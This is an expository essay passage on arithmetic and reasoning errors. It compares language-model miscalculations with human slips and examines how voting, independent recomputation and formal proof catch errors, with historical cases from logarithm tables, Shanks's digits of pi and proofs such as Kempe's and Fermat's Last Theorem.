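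The result is also weaker evidence for noisy execution than it first seems. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that models memorise answers to sums they mostly see in bare form, so a sum in a story is unfamiliar and the model fails to recall the answer. If so, there may be no procedure to disturb. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for 36 × 6, but it can't fully explain how models add long numbers. There are more than 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that gets most such sums right can't have memorised them.

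A second experiment from the same work gives clearer support. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the model chose the right steps for each of 100 problems, ignoring arithmetic errors. With numbers in the millions, Gemma 2 2B chose the right steps for 59 problems when given one attempt, and for 94 at least once when given 48 attempts. Random guessing would be unlikely to reach 94, although 48 attempts do allow for some luck. The model could usually produce the right method, but it often produced a different one.

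### Unfamiliar versions of a task

If errors are only noise in a procedure, a system that has the procedure should be able to apply it to a new version of the task, such as addition in base 9. Base 9 has nine digits, 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine. To add 27 and 16, one adds 7 and 6 to get one nine and four left over, then writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 44. Someone who slips back into base ten will write 43.

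Low accuracy in such a test would not by itself show that a system lacks the rule. Adults who know how to carry also write 43 sometimes, because they have used base ten all their lives. It is more informative to check whether the errors go away with care and written steps. A person who understands carrying needs only to be told that columns now carry at nine.

Large numbers are a milder version of the same test, since the rule stays the same and only the size is unfamiliar. Shrestha and colleagues found that about 95% of the numbers in the word problems they started from were below 1,000. They replaced the numbers with larger ones in stages, up to ten million. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong only because of arithmetic or copying errors.

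| Model | Numbers of the original length | Numbers from 1 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 9.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% |

We would expect this rise in people too, since longer sums have more steps. More surprisingly, most of the models also chose the wrong steps more often. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate of such errors rose from 24.3% to 38.5%, although the problems needed the same reasoning as before. A larger number of dance classes doesn't change whether to add or multiply. If a clerk began multiplying where he should add, just because the figures were large, we would doubt that he had understood the task.

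This evidence against noisy execution is now partly out of date. GPT-4o got 5.1% of steps wrong with small numbers and 5.3% with large ones, and the error rate of o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed no upward trend. These were among the best models of early 2025, and several newer models have since multiplied nine-digit numbers without error. But Barman and colleagues' results from October 2026 show that the problem hasn't disappeared. Stronger models may have learned more general methods, or their training may have covered more of the range that people test.

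### Recognising one's own error

Noticing a slip is good evidence that someone accepts the rule they broke. A person who looks back at 7,002 and says "no, I forgot to carry" is applying the rule to their own work. But a clerk's error can be a slip even if the clerk never notices it.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models check a sum. They wrote short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", changed one of the two appearances of the answer to a wrong number, and had each model judge whether the solution was valid. A model got a case right only if it both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct one. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B got about 99% of cases right, two other models just under 90%, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B about 60%.

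The researchers then put the same wrong number in both the equation and the answer: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". All four models had great difficulty detecting the error, and the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell to about 12%, even though every model could work out 5 + 8 correctly every time. The models had been checking whether the two numbers matched, not whether the sum was right.

The reason appears to be the order in which the network does things. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the model makes the comparison in its middle layers, using components that respond when the digits in the two places agree. The correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, after the comparison. When they copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the difficult cases improved by around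 81%.

These models had the right answer, but too late to use it in the check. This resembles a person who signs off a bill and realises on the way home that the total was wrong. The comparison is limited because the solutions came from the researchers, not the models, and because the models gave their verdict immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can redo the sum in the text and compare the result with the first one.

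Reasoning models get a lot of practice at going back over their work, but this doesn't always help them find their errors. In Zhang and Graf's test, each model multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers three times. The reasoning model o1 got all 30 right. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, got only four right, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the extra reasoning training, got 28. Zhang and Graf describe R1 as "overthinking" and say it reflected so much on intermediate steps that it overlooked parts of the calculation it needed.

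A hint doesn't always help either. Qwen3-4B corrected almost none of its wrong digits when Wen and colleagues told it that a step looked incorrect. A pupil told the same by a teacher would at least add up the column again. But Qwen3-4B is a small model, and o1, a model from 2024, could already reliably multiply long numbers when it wrote out its reasoning. It isn't clear how much of that success came from catching errors and how much from not making them.

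### Four wrong answers compared

Some errors count as slips under one criterion but not another. The table compares a tired clerk who forgets a carry, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, a calculator with a broken circuit, and a model that writes a wrong digit while its internal state holds the right one.

| | Clerk | Pupil | Calculator | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment works as it should | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
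| Has a method that gives right answers | Yes | No | Only in its design | For most familiar sums |
| Error conflicts with its other answers | Yes | Only if the pupil checks by adding | Not if the fault is constant | Often |
| Can recognise the error | Often | Rarely without help | No | Sometimes |
| Intended to follow the correct rule | Yes | Yes, but has the wrong one | No, though its makers did | Disputed |

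The clerk meets every condition for a slip. The pupil wants to subtract correctly and follows the chosen method exactly, but the method is wrong. The calculator makes what Turing called an error of functioning. If a broken circuit drops every carry, the calculator will answer 28 to 19 + 19, as Smith does, but this is an error only because its makers and users intended it to add correctly.

The model is closest to the clerk in the middle rows of the table. When Qwen3-4B wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could often use a probe to read the right one from its activations, which is hard to reconcile with the model having no correct method. But the network may not use the information a probe can read. To establish that the model departed from its own result, one would have to show that the digit the probe reads normally determines what the model writes, and that something interfered in this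 case.

Some language model errors are therefore slips in a limited sense, because the model has a method that works on most sums of that kind and departed from it. Errors that begin when sums go beyond the range of the training examples are more like bugs. Philosophers who deny that a model can also mean to follow the method may be right. Their reason is that a model doesn't answer to other people for its sums as a bookkeeper does. But this would be true even if the model got the same digits wrong as the bookkeeper, from the same causes, so it doesn't help us predict which digits a model will get wrong or whether a second attempt will correct them.

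## When repeating a calculation removes errors

Repeating a sum corrects an error only if the second attempt doesn't go wrong in the same way. When several people do the same sum and take a vote, whether the vote removes an error depends less on its cause than on how many of them make it. Suppose three pupils work out 352 − 168. One has the Smaller-From-Larger bug and will answer 216 every time, but the other two answer 184 and outvote the first. If three careful clerks add up a bill on which a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, all three write down the same wrong total, even though none of them has a bug and they will probably get the next bill right.

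### Three calculators and a shared error

Suppose three calculators, which may be people or programs, are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, since any one of the three may be the one that is wrong. The chance of a correct majority is therefore

0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, or 97.2%.

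Now suppose each calculator is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of these errors have a common cause that makes all three wrong together. The common cause affects 5% of sums. In the other 95%, each calculator makes independent errors at a rate p, and its total error rate is still 10%, so

0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10, which gives p ≈ 0.0526.

In those sums, the majority is right with probability (1 − p)³ + 3(1 − p)²p ≈ 0.992. It is never right in the sums with the common cause, so its overall probability of being right is 0.95 × 0.992 ≈ 94.2%. Adding more calculators can reduce only the independent errors.

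| Number of calculators | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | Just under 95% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 95% |

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The middle column is an example of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. The theorem is about a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance of a correct majority then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because the share of correct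 votes in a large group is very likely to be close to each member's chance of being right, which is above one half.

People who vote in secret may still not be independent, according to the encyclopedia, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same method. Applying the theorem separately to each set of shared circumstances may well make the remaining errors independent, but the assumption about competence then fails in some of those circumstances. In a trial with a convincing liar as a witness, for example, most jurors will be more likely to be wrong than right.

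*Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of shared circumstances in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right, which is 5% in the example above. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of the example, in which a shared failure changes everyone's error rate but needn't make everyone wrong. If a noisy room raises each member's error rate to 40% on a yes-or-no question, the majority in a group of nine will be wrong about 27% of the time, and larger groups will do better. If a misleading diagram raises the rate to 60%, the majority will be wrong about 73% of the time, and larger groups will do worse.

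A common summary of shared error is the correlation between two members' errors, written γ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. According to *Odds Law*, the share of correct votes among n members varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten by this measure. In the example with half of the errors shared, the correlation is about 0.47, so even an unlimited number would be worth only about two. But this measures how much the vote varies, not how often the majority is wrong. The members in the noisy room also have correlated errors, and a large enough group of them will still nearly always be right.

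Sums have many possible wrong answers, so agreement between two calculators can be much stronger evidence than Condorcet's theorem implies. Suppose two calculators each get 10% of sums wrong, their errors are independent, and each error is equally likely to produce any of 100 wrong answers. They will both be right in 81% of sums and agree on a wrong answer in 0.01%, so about one agreement in 8,000 will be wrong. If half of their errors are instead shared and produce the same wrong answer, about one agreement in 18 will be wrong.

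### Copied tables and human computers

Before electronic computers, people who had to multiply long numbers usually looked up the numbers' logarithms in printed tables, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Table makers often compared two printed tables and assumed that matching entries were correct. *The calculating engine*, an 1834 article in the Edinburgh Review, describes how badly this check could fail. It discusses Charles Babbage's plan for a machine to calculate and print tables. Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, attributes the article to Lardner, a science writer.

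In the 1820s, the surveyors of Ireland needed accurate tables, and a comparison of existing ones found the same six errors in several of them. Lardner reports that these errors were in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, six published in other European cities, and a Chinese set that gave no sign of being a copy. The earliest source was a table that Adriaan Vlacq published in Gouda in 1628. In one case, two pieces of type probably came loose during printing, and the printers swapped them when putting them back. A number ending in 35475 became 35875, and the next, ending in 10836, became 10436. Later table makers who dropped the last three digits still copied the errors, rounding the first number up to 36 instead of down to 35 and the second down to 10 instead of up to 11.

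Campbell-Kelly writes that for most of 300 years, every published table of logarithms derived from those of Vlacq or his predecessor Henry Briggs. Agreement among twenty such tables may therefore be no stronger evidence than a single table. Babbage's 1827 table was also a corrected copy. His readers compared the proofs with several earlier tables and found 32 errors just before the printer made the plates, and eight more afterwards. Such comparisons were good at catching new printing errors, but they could catch an inherited error only if one of the other tables no longer contained it.

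A real test required a table that someone had calculated separately. Babbage owned a French manuscript whose author had not known of Michael Taylor's English tables of 1792, and comparing the two revealed nineteen errors in Taylor's. Eighteen were errors in carrying, with eleven entries missing a carry and seven having one too many. The errors were not all independent, since a single missed carry in one sine had spoiled the next five as well. The Nautical Almanac, an annual book of astronomical tables for sailors, printed a list of corrections that contained an error, and the correction of that error contained another.

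Organisers of large calculations tried to make repeated calculations independent by paying different people to do them. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, Nevil Maskelyne, the first editor of the *Nautical Almanac*, hired two people, then called computers, to prepare the tables for each half of the year, and a "comparer" checked their work. In France in the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony employed nearly a hundred computers, and at least two of them worked out each number separately.

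Lardner reports that Prony often received the same wrong number from three or more people working separately. In another case, two human computers gave the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, and the man who checked the catalogue missed it. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error, recalculated the position and got the same wrong number himself. He noticed his mistake only when he went through the calculation again. Something in the calculation presumably led people to make the same mistake each time. Lardner concluded that using separate computers was the best check available, especially when they used different methods, but that even then their agreement did not guarantee a correct result.

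Table makers could also check an entry against its neighbours. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 differ by 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and these differences always increase by 2. If a computer writes 26 instead of 25, the increases become 2, 2, 3, 0 and 3, which show where the error is. The check works even if two computers write 26, because it doesn't repeat their multiplication.

Prony's computers used the same idea to build tables by addition alone, starting from a few known values and their differences. A wrong starting value can produce a table that passes the check. Someone who builds a table of squares but starts with a difference of 4 instead of 3 will write 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29. The differences still increase by 2, but only the first number is a square. The first cotangent in the *Opus Palatinum*, a book of trigonometric tables from 1596, was also wrong. Because of how the other cotangents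 were calculated, the error shrank gradually over 86 pages instead of standing out in one place.

A later set of logarithms to 28 places combined the advantages of both approaches. According to *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, the maker of the set calculated the logarithm of each prime number from two different sets of other primes. For example, 7² is one less than 2 × 5², while 7⁴ is one more than 2⁵ × 3 × 5². Either relation gives the logarithm of 7 after a small correction, and the two calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong digits.

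### Shanks's digits of pi

In the 1850s William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north of England, set out to calculate hundreds of digits of π by hand. He used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239).

Each arctangent is the sum of an infinite series, x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, whose terms quickly become tiny. *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (Hayes, 2014) reconstructs Shanks's calculation of pi. Shanks had 530 decimal places in January 1853, extended them to 607 that spring, and published 707 in 1873, but the digits were all wrong from the 528th place on.

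The first error was a slip in copying. The term 1/(497 × 5⁴⁹⁷) is a repeating decimal, so to extend it Shanks only had to copy digits he had already worked out. He left out the third 0 in 0080482897 and wrote 0084828973, which moved all the later digits one place to the left. This made the term wrong from about the 530th place, and because the formula for π multiplies the series by 16, the error appears two places earlier in π. Hayes counts at least four mistakes in the 80 or so digits Shanks added that spring, and two of them remain unexplained. When Shanks returned to the calculation twenty years later, he built on the same wrong terms.

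A separate calculation published in 1854 had confirmed the first 500 digits. According to Ferguson, Smith and Wrench (1947), in *A New Approximation to π*, no one seems to have checked the later ones until 1945, when D. F. Ferguson calculated π with a different formula:

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985).

Ferguson's digits disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th place. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, Ferguson went over his own work and the disagreement remained. Two conflicting values show only that at least one is wrong, so Ferguson's other checks were important. After each division, he multiplied the result back to see whether he got the original number. He also did this check after copying a term, which would have caught Shanks's missing zero.

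Meanwhile, Levi Smith and John Wrench were recalculating π with Machin's formula. In January 1947 they had 808 places, and Ferguson's 710 places agreed with theirs. But after Ferguson extended his own calculation, Ferguson and Wrench (1948) corrected twelve digits beyond the 720th place. In both cases, the errors lay just beyond the digits that a second person had calculated separately. Smith and Wrench made their errors despite checking long stretches of digits by comparing remainders after division by 10¹⁰ + 1.

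A check can reuse part of the original work if an error would affect the two results differently. In 1961, Daniel Shanks and John Wrench used a computer to calculate π to 100,000 places with one formula and checked it with another. The formulas shared two arctangents, which the first multiplied by 8 and 4 and the second by 32 and −20. An error in either arctangent would therefore have made the two values of π disagree. The values did disagree after 70,695 places, and they traced the fault and corrected it.

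### Votes among language models

The simplest way to repeat a calculation with a language model is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, removes errors that vary between attempts but not errors that repeat. Suppose a model answers 4,867 + 3,135 with 8,002 in 70% of attempts and with 7,002 in the other 30%. A majority of three attempts will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. But if the model gives 7,002 in 70% of attempts, a majority of three will be right only 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven 8%. Over a whole test, as the number of attempts per question grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

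Asking different models could help more if they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote among separately trained models can choose answers better than a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. According to its analysis, the vote's success depends mainly on how the models' errors differ.

Different models often make the same mistakes, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

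More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. After Kim and colleagues allowed for other features, having the same developer raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points in the first set of questions and seven in the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that models used to judge other models' answers were about as correlated across companies as within one. Choosing models from different companies therefore provides much less independence than it seems to. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

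Some of this agreement probably comes from the multiple-choice questions. Test writers try to make one or two wrong options tempting, so people who answer wrongly would also agree more often than by chance. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people, so their figures don't show that models share more errors than people do. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one to which all 37 gave the same answer. Such a question could reveal a common misconception, but a mistake in the key is the first thing to check for.

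Newer evidence shows that voting can fail to remove errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" these answers but that voting can't recover them. The 98.4% figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because if the questions had four options each, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of them.

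These studies mostly used questions with fixed options, so they don't show how often models would agree on a wrong sum. Bie and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the kind of error. When GPT-5 and Gemini misalign the same numbers, they will often get different answers, because they appear to split digits into tokens differently. An error at a close carry allows fewer wrong answers, so a tired clerk and a language model could both wrongly add 4,867 and 3,135 to get 7,902, for different reasons.

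A simple majority may not be the best rule when one kind of error is worse than the other. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then used it to choose how many votes to require when accepting something false is worse than rejecting something true, or vice versa. A stricter rule can reduce the more harmful errors, but it can't catch a wrong answer that every voter accepts.

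### Checking an answer by another method

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind answers instead of counting the answers. For sums, it is often even better to test the answer with a different kind of calculation. A short program adds 4,867 and 3,135 without tokens or noisy carries, so it has no particular reason to go wrong where a language model does. Subtracting 3,135 from 8,002 also checks the sum with a different calculation, but someone who has trouble with carrying may also have trouble with borrowing.

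An old check called casting out nines is quicker but weaker. The checker adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left, and counts 9 as 0. In the sum 4,867 + 3,135, the first number gives 7 and the second gives 3, which add up to 10 and so to 1. The correct answer, 8,002, also gives 1, but 7,002 gives 0 and must be wrong. The check can't detect digits in the wrong order, so 8,020 passes. The remainders that Smith and Wrench used for π were a much stronger version of this check.

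Redoing a calculation with a different method doesn't help if the calculation was set up wrongly. In Panko's example of the wall, someone who forgets that there are two workers calculates 3 × 8 = 24 hours of labour instead of 48. A program given 3 × 8 will also return 24, and dividing 24 by 8 will correctly give 3. To find the mistake, someone has to go back to the original instructions.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. The simplest way to split 8,051 into two smaller factors is to try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. The first prime that divides it evenly is the twenty-third, 83, and the other factor is 97. Anyone can check this answer with a single multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, without knowing whether the factors came from trial division, a lucky guess or a very unreliable language model.

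The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows rapidly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 products of single digits, which a computer does almost instantly. Factoring their 200-digit product by trying every prime up to the smaller factor would take more than 10⁹⁶ divisions. Better methods exist, but they also take far longer than the check. For problems like this, a solver that is right once in a hundred attempts can be useful, because a reliable check will pick out the correct answer, which a majority vote would discard.

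Checking an addition by subtracting one number from the answer takes about as long as adding the numbers did. Checking also had only a small speed advantage for the digits of π in 1961, when Shanks and Wrench's computer took eight hours and one minute for the original run and four hours and 22 minutes for the check.

Checking an answer can also take as much work as finding it when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If someone says that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, there are no factors to multiply as a check. The claim is true, but a checker who receives only the claim may have to try all the possible prime divisors again. Mathematicians know how to write a short certificate that a number is prime, and a solver can make the check easier by supplying one, but many other claims have no known short certificate. For example, adding up the length of a delivery route through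 fifty towns is easy, but confirming that no route is shorter is usually much harder.

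## Why mathematicians come to agree on results

One short calculation can't confirm a theorem about every whole number or every possible map. Mathematicians have to check the argument for the theorem, and they make mistakes in arguments just as they do in sums.

David Hume wrote in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the rules of mathematics are "certain and infallible" but the people who apply them are not. He therefore thought that someone who has just found a proof should treat its result as only probable. A mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over the proof, more confident still when his friends approve of it, and most confident when the whole learned world does. Hume added that merchants don't trust a long account just because numbers are certain, and that they rely on its layout as an extra safeguard.

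Suppose a new proof has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and each careful reader has a 50% chance of spotting it if it is there. If ten people read the proof separately and find nothing, the chance of an error falls to about one in 4,000. As with repeated sums, the chance falls much less if there are errors that all the readers would miss.

Hume went on to argue that we should also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that doubt, and so on, until no confidence remains. This doesn't follow, because each doubt can be smaller than the last. If the first leaves 90% of our confidence, the second leaves 99% of what remains, the third 99.9%, and so on, we will keep about 89% however long the series continues. On a second look, we may also find that our first estimate was too pessimistic. Hume said that nobody had ever sincerely believed the sceptical conclusion.

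### Mistakes that don't become traditions

Friends' approval also makes people more confident in their religious and political beliefs, yet different groups never come to agree on these. The philosopher Jody Azzouni argues that mathematics is unusual among social practices because mathematicians do come to agree.

When mathematicians discover that a theorem is false, they give it up, along with whatever depends on it, even if they have been using it for decades. With most customs, by contrast, a mistake becomes the new custom if enough people make it and pass it on. For example, the name Madagascar originally belonged, in a slightly different form, to part of the African mainland. People applied it to the island by mistake, and it is now the island's accepted name.

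Cognition and Culture's *Why do mathematicians always agree?*, a blog post about Azzouni's argument, gives the example of Edward Nelson, who announced a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, contradicts itself. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found a mistake in the proof. Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim, and no school of followers kept defending it.

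Deliberate attempts to change mathematics have also failed to split it. In the early twentieth century, L. E. J. Brouwer wanted mathematicians to stop proving that something exists without showing how to construct it. Most carried on as before, and Brouwer's stricter mathematics became another branch of the subject, whose proofs other mathematicians can check. For over a century, British mathematicians used different calculus methods from mathematicians on the continent, and their work suffered for it. But they did not reject the continental results, and eventually adopted the continental methods.

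Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a particular conclusion follows from particular assumptions, but they disagree about what proofs are for. *As Thurston Says* reviews evidence that their opinions on mathematical practice are varied and unstable. According to a comment on the blog post, John von Neumann complained that mathematicians who disagree go off in new directions instead of resolving the conflict as physicists do.

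### Where the agreement comes from

Many philosophers explain the agreement by what they call the standard view of proof, which holds that a correct informal proof corresponds to a formal one, in which every step follows a stated rule. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes and criticises this view. Yacin Hamami holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if people can routinely translate it into a formal proof. Jeremy Avigad requires only that they could do so with enough work. Azzouni holds that an informal proof indicates that a formal derivation exists, and that mathematicians agree because the existence of a derivation isn't a matter of taste.

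One difficulty is that mathematicians agreed about proofs for about two thousand years before anyone wrote a fully formal one. Azzouni answers that they followed the rules of logic without being able to state them, as people follow the grammar of their own language. The rules that logicians wrote down in the late nineteenth century fitted the existing proofs. Another critic, Fenner Tanswell, points out that people can formalise one informal proof in many ways, so it is unclear which derivation the proof is supposed to indicate. Avigad thinks this is an advantage, since a reader can be confident that at least one derivation exists without having a particular one in mind.

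A second explanation is that people share certain mental abilities. Peoples who developed counting separately all count and add small numbers the same way, and no one has found a community that adds by a rule like Kripke's "quus". Azzouni thinks these abilities are only part of the explanation, because speakers of a language also share the ability to follow its rules, yet those rules change over the centuries.

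Training is a third, partial explanation. Teachers correct children's sums, and supervisors show research students which steps a proof may leave out. But parents teach table manners just as persistently, and table manners differ greatly between countries. Training alone also doesn't explain why mathematicians in Greece, India and China, who had different teachers, found the same relation between the sides of a right-angled triangle. Ernest (2026), in *Questions for a Social Practice Philosophy of Mathematics Based on Later Wittgenstein*, makes the certainty of mathematical knowledge one of the tests a social account of mathematics must pass.

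The fourth explanation is that mathematical results depend on one another. Someone who uses a false theorem where it fails will eventually contradict another result, much as Ferguson's digits of π contradicted Shanks's. A theorem is also less likely to be false if it has several different proofs.

These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main one | Evidence |
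|---|---|---|
| Proofs correspond to formal derivations | People can formalise accepted proofs, and get stuck where a proof is wrong | Generally true of famous theorems; few people have tried it with ordinary papers |
| People share mental abilities | Agreement is weaker where intuition fails | Mathematicians agree about five-dimensional shapes that nobody can picture |
| Training enforces conformity | Separate schools accept conflicting results | This has happened, but rarely for long |
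| Results depend on one another | Errors last longest in results that people seldom use | Several examples fit |

A better test would be to have mathematicians from different schools independently check the same unpublished proofs, some of them faulty. If training were the main cause of agreement, verdicts should differ between schools. If proofs correspond to formal derivations, the verdicts should match the results of formalising the proofs. There seems to be no large study of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from past mistakes.

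### Kempe's map colouring

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe set such a country aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the country back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he had to free one, for example by starting from a red neighbour and swapping red and green throughout the connected group of red and green countries that included it. This works when there are four neighbours. With five, he sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed he could make both.

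In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which either of Kempe's two colour swaps works alone, but making both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. The four-colour theorem itself turned out to be true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a long computer calculation. Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough.

Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof of the four-colour theorem in 1880, and Julius Petersen showed in 1891 that it was wrong too. For about ten years, mathematicians therefore had two incorrect published proofs of a true theorem. Their agreement during that time did not depend on having a formal version of either proof. But once Heawood's map exposed the error in Kempe's proof, nobody went on teaching that proof as a rival account of the subject.

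### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

The Italian geometers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries are a harder case for Azzouni, because their problems went beyond a single step. They studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations, and relied heavily on intuition about what happens in typical cases. Their best work was excellent, but some of them came to accept arguments that left out too much.

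Francesco Severi, a leader of the school, claimed in 1946 that a surface of degree n has at most

(n + 2)(n + 1)n/6 − 4

nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. For degree six, the formula gives 56 − 4 = 52. Beniamino Segre pointed out that the claim was wrong, and a surface of degree six called the Barth sextic has 65 nodes. In 1934 Severi had also claimed that a certain way of classifying collections of points on a surface needs only finitely many dimensions. In 1968 David Mumford showed that this is false for a large class of surfaces.

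These theorems did not survive, but much of the school's classification of surfaces did, after later geometers reproved it with more precise definitions. The Russian geometer Yuri Manin, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, considered poor definitions the main obstacle to checking a proof. Readers can usually find the flaws in a proof if its definitions are strict, but they can't tell what the author is claiming if the definitions are vague.

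*Accepted proofs* (2023) asks in its subtitle whether an accepted proof is an objective truth or just "culturally robust". For a while, some of the Italian theorems were only culturally robust, so training can sustain local agreement on false results for decades. But later geometers went through the Italian results, keeping those they could prove and rejecting those they could refute, rather than leaving them as a separate tradition.

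### Voevodsky's errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, later described two serious errors in his own work. One was in a paper from the early 1990s that became part of the foundation of his theory of motivic cohomology. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it without noticing the error. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then found that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

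The other error was in a paper he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that its main theorem could not be true, but did not identify the faulty step. Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013, when he concluded that Simpson was right and that this time the theorem itself was false.

For fifteen years, then, two published arguments contradicted each other, and mathematicians did not settle which was wrong. Voevodsky blamed trust, observing that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when its author is respected and it resembles arguments known to be correct. If so, Hume's "approbation of his friends" is sometimes weak evidence that a proof is correct, because the friends are relying on the author's reputation. The experience led Voevodsky to spend much of his later career on proof assistants.

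### A gap in the route to Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Mathematicians found an error in it within three months, and a corrected proof appeared in 1995.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London led an effort to write a modern version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. This version uses the theory of divided powers, which are substitutes for xⁿ/n! in number systems where one can't divide by n!. Wheeler (2024), in *Mathematicians found*, relays a report that Antoine Chambert-Loir discovered an error in this theory while translating it into Lean. The faulty lemma was about sixty years old, and mathematicians quickly found a way around it. Buzzard (2025), in *Formalizing Fermat*, lists holes in old mathematics among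 the project's unexpected consequences.

Fermat's Last Theorem itself was never in much doubt. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of it, written by Claude. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Buzzard explains in *FLT*, on his blog Xena, that it follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument instead of the modern route. It therefore confirms the theorem, but doesn't by itself confirm every result along the modern route.

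This case fits the standard view best, since the attempt to write a formal proof stopped exactly where the informal one was wrong. Mathematicians could be confident in the theorem even before anyone had finished the formal proof, because they had more than one way to prove the theorem and a gap in one did not leave them without a proof.

### A proof that experts continued to dispute

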